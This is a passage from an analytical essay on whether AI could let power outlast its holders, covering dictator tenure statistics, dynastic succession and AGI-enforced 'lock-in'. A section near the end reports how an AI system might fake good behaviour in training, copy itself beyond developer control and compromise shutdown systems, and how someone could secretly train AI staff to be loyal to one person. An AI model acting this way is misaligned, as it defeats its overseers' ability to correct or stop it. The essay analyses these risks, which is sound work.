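
The middle row is a crude calculation from a small group of rulers, most of whom ran much weaker states than the Soviet Union. It probably exaggerates the danger to an ageless ruler, because some of these men lost power partly through age. Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe was 93 when his army removed him in 2017, and a stroke had badly weakened Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria years before protests forced him out in 2019. Stalin also had nuclear weapons from 1949, so he was unlikely to be overthrown by a foreign invasion, as Saddam Hussein was.

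Even so, Caplan's estimate implies that Stalin was about nine times safer than other rulers of his type. Many historians believe that in his last months he was preparing to purge the men closest to him, which would have given them good reason to act first. A reasonable guess lies between 13% and 80%, and Sandberg's average does not narrow that range much.

### The few whom nobody can remove

A few exceptionally secure rulers could matter more than all the others. For this reason, one participant in *Against immortality*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, found Sandberg's figures only somewhat reassuring. The participant suggested that perhaps 2% of dictators would work out how to hold their country for a thousand years or more, and doubted that the available data were rich enough to reveal this.

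Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 98% of ageless rulers face a constant hazard of losing power of 6.25% a year, so they last 16 years on average. About 0.2% of them, or e^(−100/16), would still be in power after a century. If the other 2% face a hazard of only 0.1% a year, about 90% of them would still be in power after a century.

Out of 10,000 rulers, then, about 19 of the 9,800 ordinary ones and about 181 of the 200 secure ones last a hundred years, so secure rulers make up about nine tenths of those still in power. After a thousand years, only about 74 rulers remain, all of them secure.

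The secure rulers also raise the average for the whole group from 16 years to about 36. Yet a researcher who studied only mortal rulers would hardly notice them. In a sample of 500 dictators, ten would be secure. If all 500 lived for at least thirty years after taking power, nearly all of those ten would still be in office at that point, along with about 75 of the other 490. Both kinds would then start dying of old age, and nobody could tell from the records which of them would otherwise have ruled for another century.

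This result depends entirely on the 0.1% annual risk. That is roughly the chance that a man in his mid-thirties in Britain dies in a given year, but here it would have to include coups, revolts, invasions, assassinations and accidents, even though many others want the ruler's job. If the secure 2% instead faced the 3.1% annual risk estimated above for old personalist rulers, only about 4% of them would last a century. Rulers who lasted that long would be very rare, and the secure group would make up about a third of them.

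Another participant in the discussion objected that a ruler who was safe at home would still have much of the world against him. Caplan's own estimates also rise sharply as the number of independent countries falls. A hazard as low as 0.1% is hard to believe in a world of competing states. It would be more plausible if one ruler controlled every state, but no dictator has come close, so past dictators provide little evidence about that case.

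### When the ruler dies and the regime doesn't

A ruler's death matters less if the people around him can replace him and carry on. In Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, Frantz and Kendall-Taylor summarised their study of the 79 deaths. They compared how regimes fared after a leader died naturally and after a leader left in another way, such as through a coup, a revolt or a term limit.

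| | After a natural death in office | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of the exit | 6% | 32% |
| Leader's average time in office | 16 years | 7 years |

Frantz and Kendall-Taylor explain the difference by the interests of the people the dictator leaves behind. When a dictator dies of natural causes, the elite around him are people who had chosen to support him until then. A fight over the succession would put their privileges at risk, so they usually agree on a successor quickly. Islam Karimov had ruled Uzbekistan since independence when he died in September 2016. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but the elite settled on the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and the handover was smooth.

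The gap between 87% and 43% does not, however, measure how harmless a ruler's death is. Many of the other exits were themselves regime collapses. A revolution that drives out a dictator ends both his career and his regime, so comparing it with a death in office reveals little about the effect of death. The leaders who died in office had also ruled more than twice as long as the rest. They had survived the dangerous early years and built regimes that were already sturdy before they died.

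It is fairer to compare the period after a dictator's death with an ordinary year. Geddes and colleagues list 280 autocratic regimes over 4,587 years of rule. Even if all of them had collapsed by 2010, which they hadn't, only about 6% would have ended in an average year. By the year after a dictator's death, 13% had ended. That suggests the deaths raised the risk of collapse, although part of the difference may come from counting a period somewhat longer than twelve months. Over five years, 24% of the regimes ended, compared with about 27% at a steady rate of 6% a year. The danger seems to have been concentrated just after the death, and most regimes survived it.

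Dictatorships were more likely to collapse after the leader's death where one man had accumulated more of the power. Highly personalised dictatorships, with no strong party or military behind them, collapsed in 22% of cases, compared with 6% for dictatorships that had such institutions. This supports the view that institutions decide how much a death matters. It also means that death most often ended the regimes of the rulers people worry about most, though nearly four in five of those regimes survived.

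A regime that survives its ruler's death can still change its policies, as Stalin's and Mao's did. Karimov's successor, Mirziyoyev, kept Uzbekistan authoritarian, but he let the currency float, released some political prisoners and repaired relations with neighbouring countries. A researcher would count Karimov's regime as intact, even though some of its aims were no longer his.

There is a little evidence that this happens often. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found in 2022 that repression tends to ease in the five years after an authoritarian leader goes, most of all when he was a personalist who had ruled for at least 20 years. Part of that may be a return to normal, because repression also tends to rise towards the end of such a long reign. But democracy followed in only 8% of cases where the leader was a personalist who was at least 65 and had served 20 years or more.

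So the 87% is a poor measure of the *share passed on* in the simple model above. It is good evidence that a ruling group can keep its palaces, army and police when its leader dies. Determining whether the group keeps doing what he wanted requires evidence about policy, like the growth figures of Jones and Olken.

### Families that passed on a throne

Monarchies had a successor ready more often than most dictatorships do, and in some of them power grew over many generations. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that because every ruler dies, states needed an "artificial eternity of life", and that the right of succession provided it. Kokkonen and Sundell use his phrase in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* to introduce their later work with Jørgen Møller on 27 European monarchies. They found that primogeniture was associated with fewer civil wars at successions, fewer depositions,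 longer reigns and longer-lasting dynasties.

Their 2014 study of the 961 monarchs also used a Cox model to estimate the effect on depositions. They stopped counting a king's years when he died naturally, so the hazard measured only the danger from domestic rivals. It was 75% lower for kings under primogeniture than for elected kings, and 63% lower after allowing for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state.

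Perhaps only kings who were already secure could impose primogeniture on their nobles, which would make the rule more a sign of safety than a cause of it. Kokkonen and Sundell therefore compared each state with itself at other times, so the result depended on the dozen or so states that had changed their succession rule. The hazard under primogeniture was still about 65% lower. This rules out the explanation that some countries were simply more orderly than others, but a state may still have changed its rule just when its kings were getting stronger.

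Parliaments also seem to have protected kings, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for primogeniture. Kings were deposed at about half the rate in states where a parliament met, perhaps because nobles with a say in government had more to lose from a revolt. But that difference disappeared when each state was compared only with itself at different times.

Whole states followed a similar pattern. Of the 19 that kept primogeniture throughout, ten were still independent at the end of the period and only one, Mallorca, was conquered. The others mostly lost their independence through marriages that united two crowns, which was hardly a defeat for the families concerned. All 11 states that kept election or inheritance by brothers lost their independence, nine of them through conquest. Kokkonen and Sundell call this evidence tentative. Their figures also suggest that primogeniture made states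 more vulnerable to foreign enemies for the first two or three centuries, possibly because it produced so many inexperienced kings.

Krishnarajan, Moller and Sundell found that sons, daughters, brothers and sisters all helped protect a monarch from his own elite and from foreign powers. A king's death remained dangerous, but the research Opalo quotes shows that wars of succession became far rarer as hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

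A dynasty whose main aim is to keep the family on the throne can pass on much of its power, because most heirs share that aim. This is a strong point against the claim that mortality necessarily breaks up what a ruler has built. But mortality still mattered under primogeniture, which worked partly because an heir could count on his father's death and wait for it.

A few modern dictators who were not monarchs have also passed power to their sons. When François Duvalier of Haiti died in 1971, his 19-year-old son succeeded him and ruled until an uprising in 1986. After an assassin killed Anastasio Somoza García of Nicaragua in 1956, two of his sons ruled in turn, and the family held power until the revolution of 1979. In both countries, the founder's death threatened the family's rule less than later rivals did.

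### Ministers who founded dynasties

A minister's power usually lasted only while both he and his ruler lived. Some families of ministers avoided this limit by making the ruler depend on them.

The mayors of the palace were the chief officials of the Frankish kings, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany. Pippin of Herstal defeated his rivals at the battle of Tertry in 687 and dominated the kingdom until he died in 714. His death set off a war over the succession, which his son Charles Martel won. Charles became so strong that he left the throne empty when the king died in 737. After Charles died in 741, his sons Carloman and Pippin the Short divided his power between them and put a new king on the throne. Carloman soon retired to a monastery, and in 751 Pippin, the father of Charlemagne, deposed the king with the pope's approval and took the crown himself.

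In Japan, the Hōjō family ruled for 130 years as regents to the shoguns, the military rulers who had pushed the emperors aside. Hōjō Tokimasa, the father-in-law of the first shogun, became regent in 1203. After an assassin killed the last shogun of the original line in 1219, the Hōjō brought in a small child from an aristocratic Kyoto family as his successor, and later they used imperial princes. They often sent a shogun home once he was old enough to cause trouble. The family's leaders also learned to rule without holding the regency. Hōjō Tokiyori resigned as regent in 1256 but ran the government until his death in 1263. The Hōjō fell in 1333, when several of their leading vassals turned on them.

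The Ranas of Nepal lasted almost as long. Jung Bahadur became prime minister in 1846 after a massacre in which his men killed many of the country's leading nobles. He had the king make the position hereditary in his family, and the Ranas kept the royal family as figureheads until 1951. The office passed from brother to brother, the arrangement that was most dangerous for European kings, and it led to coups in Nepal too. In 1885 some of the prime minister's nephews murdered him and took over. In 1901 one of those nephews deposed his brother, who had been in office for only a few months. The family still held power for more than a century, because the fights over the office were among its own members.

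These families could survive a monarch's death because they chose the next monarch, and they preferred children and figureheads. They also had their own land, soldiers and allies, which an Ottoman vizier's sons rarely inherited. They show that a servant's power could pass to his heirs and keep growing, and that it took rivals to stop it. But for each of these families, hundreds of ministers left their heirs little beyond some property, and nobody has counted those failures as Kokkonen and Sundell counted deposed kings.

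### Why dictators are getting older

How often rivals, rather than old age, end a ruler's career may also be changing. Nyrup finds in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950. The average for democratic leaders has stayed at about 55, which he attributes to democratic institutions that replace leaders regularly, regardless of age.

Nyrup tests three explanations for the change among dictators. They may be living longer because of better medicine, getting better at avoiding removal, or taking power later in life. The evidence favours the first two. Nyrup also links older dictators to slower growth, more repression and more international conflict, and he proposes stronger democratic institutions as the remedy.

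Part of this counts against the idea that death hardly mattered. If better medicine has lengthened dictators' careers, then some careers used to end earlier for lack of it. And if rivals are now less dangerous to dictators, mortality accounts for a larger share of the remaining limit on their power.

On the rough figures above, ageing adds about 2.1 percentage points to a dictator's yearly risk of losing power, and everything else adds 6.25. If dictators halved those other risks, they would last about 19 years on average. A cure for ageing would then give them another 13 years, instead of the four that Sandberg estimated.

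## The view that AI removes the limit

People who think AI removes the limit on accumulated power start from the fact that a computer file doesn't grow old. Their argument needs much more than that, because even a ruler who never aged would have rivals.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest case in *AGI and Lock-in*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Lock-in is a state in which the values of those in power become very unlikely to change for a very long time. They cite Caplan's argument about succession and Sandberg's four-year estimate, and call the size of the effect unclear. Their case doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because they think AGI could deal with disloyal colleagues, rebels and foreign enemies as well as old age.

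They claim only that lock-in would be feasible for someone who wanted it and could pay for it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill builds on their work and argues that very extensive control over the future is fairly likely to become possible this century.

### A constitution with its own enforcer

MacAskill imagines a country, company or alliance so strong that nobody can challenge it. It wants to fix a constitution for good, and it takes four steps:

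1. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
2. It gives that AGI power. The AGI might run the country itself, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and defer to the AGI in disputes about its meaning.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that the AGIs doing the daily work of enforcement still have the same goals after years of learning.

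He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever Americans disagree about their constitution. Eumenes tried something similar with Alexander the Great's empty throne, but his officers could not ask the dead king questions.

Written instructions also leave later readers unsure how the writers would have judged new cases. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, nobody can find out what the writers of the Bible would have thought about a moral problem that a new technology raises. A stored AGI could preserve much more of its founders' judgment, because it could spend a long time asking them about borderline cases and, after their deaths, judge new cases as they would have. An emulation, a working simulation of a person's brain, might preserve even more, but Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to come first.

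Under this plan, the founders still die, but they hand over control only once, to an AGI that never has to hand it over again. Suppose each handover preserves 90% of what the founders wanted. After ten handovers between human generations, about 35% would remain, whereas the AGI would still have 90%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a founder might prefer an imperfect AI successor to a long line of human ones.

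### Keeping the file intact

Computers store data as ones and zeros, and a fault can flip one to the other. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and use the majority value at each position. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at some position, the majority is wrong about three times in a trillion. Better methods exist, and the noisy-channel theorem in information theory implies that, for long enough messages, a modest, fixed amount of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as anyone likes.

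Small mistakes in a running AI system's calculations could also build up over many steps. To prevent this, engineers can split a calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass the most common answer to the next part. If the unprotected calculation takes w steps, the protected one takes a number of steps proportional to w log w. Going from a million original steps to a trillion therefore only doubles the work needed per original step.

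These methods work for digital data, and they assume that faults occur independently. The assumption is reasonable for tiny hardware faults but fails for a meteor that destroys the whole computer, so the institution also has to keep copies far apart.

### The arithmetic of copies

To illustrate how much protection the copies give, suppose five data centres each hold a copy of the weights, and each copy has an independent 10% chance of destruction in any year. The chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Over a century, the chance of this happening is about 1 in 1,000, as long as someone replaces every lost copy before the next year begins.

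Without replacements, the copies don't last. The chance that all five have gone after t years is

(1 − 0.9^t)⁵,

which comes to 12% after ten years and 52% after twenty. Five copies that nobody looked after would probably not outlast one long reign.

Now suppose that someone does replace them, but that there is also a 1% chance each year that a single order or law removes every copy at once. The total yearly risk is

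0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01001,

which is almost exactly 1%. The single order is a thousand times as dangerous as five separate accidents. If the institution doubles the number of copies to ten, the accidental risk falls to 1 in 10 billion and the total stays at 1%. At that rate the institution has about a 63% chance of losing everything within a century.

So the argument depends much more on whether the copies are independent than on how many there are, and distance alone doesn't make them independent. If one company owns all five data centres, its managers can delete every copy in an afternoon, and a government with authority over the company can make them do it. The copies might also share a software flaw, or they might all be unreadable without the same encryption key.

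Finnveden and colleagues accept that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could remove every copy. They worry little about natural catastrophes, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century, or roughly one in a million per year. Asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions become global disasters mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks the sun and kills crops, and AI systems that ran on nuclear power would not need sunlight or crops. Deliberate action is much harder to rule out, and their answer is an institution that nobody else can defeat.

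### Aims that might not stay put

An intact file is useful to the founders only if the system that runs from it pursues their aims. Getting an AI system to do what its builders intend is called the alignment problem, and Finnveden and colleagues say that nobody has solved it. They think lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The systems don't have to be cleverer than humans. A dominant institution could also ban more dangerous AI, and without that competition it could use slow and expensive methods of inspection. And the founders might be content with a system that shared most of their values.

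Aligned AI could be more reliable than human officials, who nearly always care about their own survival and status too. Testers could put an AI system through many simulated crises before trusting it with a real one. They might also learn to read its intentions from its internal calculations.

But a perfectly stored system can still change through use. It has to learn about the world to act competently, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of what it knows, as human values seem to be, learning could shift them. Error correction doesn't prevent this *value drift*, because the computer has made no errors. The main remedies are to have less experienced copies supervise the experienced ones and to restore systems to an earlier state. An institution very worried about drift could also forbid the philosophical inquiry and new technology that might unsettle its systems. This kind of lock-in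 would be easier to achieve and worse to live under, because the institution would no longer consider new ideas.

### Why the argument needs a dominant power

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution with uncontested military and economic power. It could give every essential job to aligned AI systems, so a strike could not stop it, and it could use more of them to watch everyone else.

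They argue that the institution could afford to watch every person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware that performed at least roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain. One AI watcher for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. The claim therefore rests on cheaper computing and a much richer world. In the past, computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. At the slow end of that range, the watchers would still cost about as much after ten years as the whole world economy produced in 2022. But the institution probably wouldn't need to watch everyone all the time. It could concentrate on stopping people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving for space without permission.

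Their main doubt about this part is cybersecurity. A single attack might bring down a centralised world but not a decentralised one. This is another form of the 1% risk from the arithmetic of copies, since the central control that protects the copies from outsiders also gives them a shared weakness.

The assumption that one power will dominate plays most of the role that mortality plays in Caplan's argument. Hanson doubts that immortality could produce such dominance. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that one power will dominate the world within decades of AGI, because a small lead in AI could quickly become a decisive one. A single country could lock in its own constitution without dominating the others, but the constitution would last only if the country kept its share of world power. Two countries might also sign a treaty and have AI systems on both sides enforce it, but each would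 have to verify what the other's systems were built to do.

A government also does not have to secure permanent power all at once. MacAskill describes a world government that can probably hold power for ten years and uses that time to secure the next twenty, then uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 90% chance of surviving the first period, and the risk of losing power halves with each later period, so its chances of surviving those are 95%, 97.5% and so on. Multiplying the chances for all periods gives an 81% chance that it never loses power. If the chance stayed at 90% for every period, the government would certainly lose power eventually, but it would have a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which total about 10,000 years.

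The future is less settled if several such powers exist. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's short summary of his paper, asked what would happen if undying institutions with conflicting values fought one another. The reader suspected that something like natural selection would then decide the future. MacAskill's best answer is that defence might become much easier than attack, especially between distant star systems, so that each power could keep what it had. That is possible, but as he says, past advantages for the defender, such as castles, have been temporary.

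### How confident they are

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are much surer of some steps than of others.

| Step | What it assumes | Their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the founders' aims without loss | Digital storage, with independent small errors | "Solid" |
| Building AI that shares those aims | Human-level AI and a solution to a simpler alignment problem | Likely, given enough time and investment |
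| Preventing value drift | Close supervision and testing | More likely than not |
| Defeating all opponents | Uncontested military and economic power | "Solid", except against aliens |
| Lasting millions of years on Earth | Willingness to give up growth and new technology if necessary | Especially confident |
| Lasting trillions of years | Spread into space and no powerful aliens | More likely than not, with 20% as a cautious minimum |

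In all of this, they are confident that such an institution could exist. If alignment fails, they think AI systems with unintended goals are more likely to end up in charge than human politics is to carry on as before.

MacAskill is less sure what will happen. In his summary for Forethought, he is "not very confident" that events such as the creation of AGI-enforced institutions will occur. He puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over much of the work of research and progress becomes far faster, begins within ten years at over one in three. He also expects about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the long-run future will be to be resolved this century.

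These figures are judgements by people who have thought hard about the question, and no experiment supports them. The steps they rate as solid rest on well-understood engineering or on the assumption of overwhelming force. Success would depend most on the steps about aims, and for those they can say only that they know of no convincing objection.

### What copying adds to long life

An ageless Stalin would still have depended on insiders who might remove him. Living longer exposes a ruler to that danger for more years without reducing it in any given year.

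Copying AI systems could weaken this limit. Developers who trust one system's aims can run ten thousand instances of it, whereas a ruler has to find ten thousand officers and keep watching them. Killing a trusted general can cripple a regime, but destroying one AI instance achieves little because another can start from the same weights. An AI deputy whose only goal is to keep a constitution in force also has no reason to push its superior aside, as a crown prince might.

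Whether copies can trust one another depends on their goals. If the goal is to keep a certain border closed, any copy that does so achieves what every other copy wants. But if the original wants to rule, every copy will want to rule, and only one of them can. Finnveden and colleagues raise this problem for brain emulations. Humans care about their own happiness in particular, so copies of one person could come into conflict.

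This counts against MacAskill's view that a Politburo full of Stalins could last indefinitely without outside interference. Each copy would suspect the others, probably correctly, of wanting its place. Stalin would be safer with AI systems that wanted his programme to succeed but did not want to take his place.

Copies with suitable aims may still diverge once they have different jobs. Two instances might start from the same weights, with one buying weapons for the army and the other running the prisons. After a year they would have different notes and have dealt with different people. If the system also changes its weights as it learns, they would no longer be copies. If both must "protect the state" and the budget can't pay for both more weapons and more guards, each may conclude from the evidence it has seen that the other is endangering the state.

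Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AI systems in different parts of an institution to develop slightly different values if each interprets the founders' goal for itself. They suggest that these systems consult a central interpreter. Even an arbitrary ruling would be better than none, because all the systems would follow it. But a central interpreter is a single point of failure, so they propose having several, which would resolve any disagreements before announcing a decision. AI systems in distant solar systems could not consult anyone quickly, so they would need rules agreed in advance.

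Voting can also correct copies that go wrong, provided their errors are largely independent. If five copies each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging an important case, a majority will be wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But if the copies came from the same weights, an argument that misleads one may mislead them all, which would raise the chance of a wrong majority to near 10%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend voting only against drift that is effectively random, and suggest giving the copies different backgrounds to make their judgements more independent. However, the more their experiences differ, the less certain it is that they still share the same aims.

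### An AI system that gathers power for itself

In these scenarios, people deliberately set up an institution that will outlive them. An AI system might also accumulate power for goals its developers never intended.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe how this could happen in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). If a model misbehaves badly after release, its developer can shut it down and correct it. A more capable system with unwanted goals might behave well in training and for some time afterwards to get a chance to gain power later. By the time anyone discovered the deception, it could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems designed to shut it down. They mention early experiments in which language models seemed to fake good behaviour to protect their longer-term goals. Some people may also give AI systems harmful goals on purpose, as the creators of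 the program ChaosGPT did soon after the release of GPT-4.

Unauthorised copying would make an AI system much harder to end. As long as the developer holds every copy, it can end them all with one decision. If some copies are on computers it doesn't control, in countries that don't cooperate, their survival depends much less on what happens to the others. Each would have to be found separately, and the system would survive if even one were missed.

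A hidden copy, however, keeps very little of its accumulated power. Richard Cromwell lived for more than half a century after he lost his office, and nobody had to obey him. An AI system in hiding would still have its skills and aims, but it would have to regain money, permissions and people's dependence on it. It is therefore easier for a system to survive by hiding than to keep its power, unless it is already too strong for anyone to remove.

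### Mortal rulers with loyal AI staff

An AI system can weaken the limit even if it has no ambitions of its own. A ruler who expects to die at 85 could use AI staff to stay in power until then and to control more of what happens afterwards.

The earlier estimates put a dictator's yearly risk at 2.1 percentage points from ageing and 6.25 from everything else, which allows a rough guess at how much longer he might last. Insiders carried out about 68% of the removals that Svolik could explain. Suppose AI staff replaced the insiders and never turned on the ruler, eliminating 68% of the 6.25 points.

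| | Rulers age normally | Rulers don't age |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 12 years in power | 16 years in power |
| AI staff that never turn on the ruler | 24 years in power | 50 years in power |

On these numbers, loyal staff would lengthen a dictator's career three times as much as a cure for ageing would, and the two together would lengthen it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The calculation is crude, because Svolik's counts leave out constitutional exits and the ruler's other enemies would adapt. It may also understate the effect, because many uprisings succeed when soldiers refuse to fire on the crowd, and AI soldiers might not refuse.

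A leader could openly order the AI systems in his army and ministries to obey him instead of the law. Someone with access to the training process could also secretly train the systems to be loyal to him, and keep that loyalty hidden until he needed it. Either method would require far fewer people to cooperate than a human coup, which depends on many officers, any of whom can refuse or warn the government. AI could therefore help people gain power as well as keep it.

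In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) extends the point to the whole population. Rulers and the rich have always depended on other people's labour, and a country's military strength has depended partly on how many people it had. After the industrial revolution, advanced economies built welfare states partly to prevent revolution. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, elites would have less reason to pay for schools or share political power. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and asks who would control the people who control the AI.

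A ruler with AI staff would still have to trust the engineers who trained and maintained the systems, any of whom might have secretly made the systems loyal to himself. The ruler would also have to trust the systems, with few people left who could check them. A usurper normally has to win over the generals one at a time, but if every officer is a copy of the same model, anyone who learns how to command one may be able to command them all. The ruler would face fewer plots, but he could lose all his power in a day if one succeeded.

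### Leaving power to the next ruler

A staff of AI systems could also change what happens when a ruler dies. If Oliver Cromwell's soldiers had been AI systems instructed to obey the lawful Protector, the officers could not have forced out his son and successor, Richard.

But Oliver would also have had to decide whether the army should follow his heir's orders or his own wishes. Staff that obey whoever holds the office make the succession safe but leave the new ruler free to change everything. If Mao had left China such a staff, Hua Guofeng might have held on to power, or Deng might have taken the top post and used the staff for his market reforms, in which case the *share passed on* would still have been low.

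AI staff that follow a dead ruler's aims, even against his heir, would preserve much more of his programme than staff that obey whoever holds the office. They would be a small version of MacAskill's enforced constitution, and a later ruler who wanted to depart from those aims would not command his own army. Such staff would have blocked Khrushchev when he released Stalin's prisoners. But their builders would have to solve the problems of drift and interpretation, because nobody could ask the dead ruler what he had meant. Staff that only obey the current ruler would not require this, so they are likely to be easier to build. AI may therefore help rulers keep power and hand an office safely to an heir well before it can hold the heir to their programme.

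### Living to 150

At least two powerful rulers have taken an interest in living longer. On 3 September 2025, a microphone picked up a conversation between Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, both 72, as they walked to a military parade in Beijing with Kim Jong Un. *Hot mic picks up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (RNZ, 2025) reports that Putin's interpreter said in Chinese that repeated organ transplants would let people grow younger as they aged and could even make them immortal. Xi replied that some predicted humans might live to 150 this century. Putin later confirmed to reporters that they had discussed the subject.

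The Intercept's *China Didn’t Want You to See This Video of Xi and Putin* (2025) adds that Xi said people are now still considered children at 70. Two days after the parade, Reuters withdrew its video because the Chinese state broadcaster, which had supplied the footage, complained of misrepresentation and demanded its removal. Reuters said it stood by the accuracy of its report.

The exchange is weak evidence of any plan. Troianovski and Buckley, in *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*, describe it as small talk, and many 72-year-olds with no political power have similar conversations. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) also points out that ageing affects the whole body, so replacing one organ after another is unlikely to stop it.

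A longer life would give a ruler more time to use his power and a stronger motive to secure it. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to produce medicine that greatly extends life, as well as AI advisers that could tell rulers exactly how to stay in office. In the past, a ruler who wanted his regime to last another century had to care about what happened after his death. A 72-year-old who expected to reach 150 would have 78 years left to live, so he could want his regime to last out of self-interest alone.

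## The view that AI systems face limits of their own

A stored model can outlast everyone who built it, but some people doubt that its power would last as long. A ruler who never aged could still lose a war, change his aims or fall behind his neighbours, and an AI system could lose its position in the same ways. It would also face a version of the crown prince problem, because an obvious way for it to gain power is to build a better system, which might then replace it.

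### Competing immortals

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson distinguishes two ways the world's guiding values might stop changing. One immortal power might take over and forbid change, or many powers might compete until the values best suited to competition had displaced the rest. MacAskill's most dramatic predictions are about a takeover, and Hanson objects that an immortal power would still have to defeat its rivals.

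Immortals could still compete with one another. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete all the time. If ten countries each had a government of ageless AI systems, each government would have nine ageless rivals. If competition from those rivals created a 2% chance of a government falling in any year, it would last only 50 years on average.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett thinks that probably no single AI system will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AI systems with unintended goals to campaign for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property instead, and people could gain from the trade too.

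Trade doesn't stop one trader from pulling ahead. If ten equally rich immortals all grow their wealth by 5% a year, their shares of the total stay the same. If one of them manages 6%, its wealth relative to each of the others doubles about every 73 years. That is too slow to matter much in a human career, but after 730 years it would be about a thousand times as rich as each rival. Competition therefore limits immortals only if none of them can keep a small advantage for centuries.

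In the Forethought paper on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid the problem of rivals by assuming a dominant institution. They add that history is weak evidence against such an institution, because a world government has been technically feasible only for a short time. They also suggest that competition might stop favouring some values over others. If people could easily give an AI system any goal, and systems with different goals were equally good at fighting and trading, a cruel government would have no advantage over a kind one of the same size.

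Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could plausibly produce dominance. In that scenario, which Hanson calls "foom", a single AI improves itself so fast that it outgrows everyone else combined. He has long been sceptical of it. He worries more about MacAskill's proposal for rules that limit competition between values while humanity reflects on them, because a central power strong enough to enforce those rules could also lock in its own values.

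### Organisations that outlived their aims

Winning would not be enough to preserve a founder's values. Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal already, yet their values often change greatly. London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade in spices. By the late 1760s it was collecting taxes in Bengal, and it ruled much of India until the British Crown took over its territories in 1858. A reader of Hanson's review added that firms also age, as founders leave, trade secrets get lost and staff become complacent.

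Barnett has similar doubts about "immortal" groups, which would have to keep the same values and roughly the same power for a very long time. He accepts that AI could make some forms of lock-in more likely, but considers more radical forms unlikely. He argues that civilisation has never had much central control over its culture, and he expects AI to speed up cultural change along with economic growth. Even if developers aligned every AI system, cultural and evolutionary pressures could still change people's values greatly.

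The best answer to both is that few of these organisations were designed to keep their aims fixed. The East India Company's shareholders wanted profits and would have objected if it had kept to spices on principle. Finnveden and colleagues list reasons states have changed: foreign powers defeated or influenced them, leaders died, new technology favoured new values, and insiders rebelled. Printing, for example, helped Protestantism to spread. A dominant institution run by loyal AI systems might face none of these pressures, so the history of human states may be a poor guide to how long it could last.

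A few founders, however, tried to make their organisation's aims permanent. Shortly before he died in 1226, Francis of Assisi dictated a testament that forbade his friars to reinterpret their rule of poverty or to ask the pope for privileges. In 1230 the friars asked Pope Gregory IX whether the testament bound them. He ruled that it did not, and he let third parties hold money for the friars' needs. The order has survived for eight centuries, but it kept to Francis's version of its aims for only a few years after his death.

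This case supports both sides. Hanson could say that even an organisation designed to stay the same changed within four years. Finnveden and colleagues could reply that the people who interpreted the rule needed houses, books and food, and that an AI interpreter would not. They also note that people's values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments, probably because such flexibility helped our ancestors survive. Developers who understood how training shapes an AI system's goals might be able to leave out most of that flexibility.

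### Software that decays

Hanson's last example is software, which is immortal and yet "consistently rots". Software rots because the world around it changes, even if its files stay the same. Many programs from the 1960s and 1970s stored the year as two digits, which was fine until the year 2000 approached and their owners had to pay for large repairs. Repairs also cause trouble, because each programmer patches code that others wrote, and eventually nobody understands the whole.

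Engineers can prevent some of this decay. They already run decades-old programs in emulators, which imitate the machines those programs were written for, and they can undo bad repairs by restoring a saved original. Few owners do this, because buying new software is usually cheaper. An institution whose main priority was preserving its founding aims would have a much stronger reason to do so.

An emulator can't help with outdated knowledge, though. A model from 2026 restored in 2060 would know nothing of the laws, weapons and people of the intervening years. To do its job it would have to learn about them, which would risk value drift. Finnveden and colleagues think drift would be especially hard to handle when a system's concepts change, because its goals depend on those concepts and may change with them. For example, a system told in 1790 to serve "the people" of the United States would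 later have had to decide whether that included women and enslaved people.

The institution could try to stop the world from changing instead. Barnett fears that restricting innovation in this way would produce decay on a much larger scale. Finnveden and colleagues also accept that an institution that halted technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before it became uninhabitable. Only a power without serious rivals could safely stop changing. Any other would have to keep learning and replacing old systems with better ones to keep up.

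### Obsolescence in place of death

A model becomes obsolete when something better is available, even if it works as well as it did when it was released. Obsolescence can end a career as surely as old age does, and in AI it currently happens much faster.

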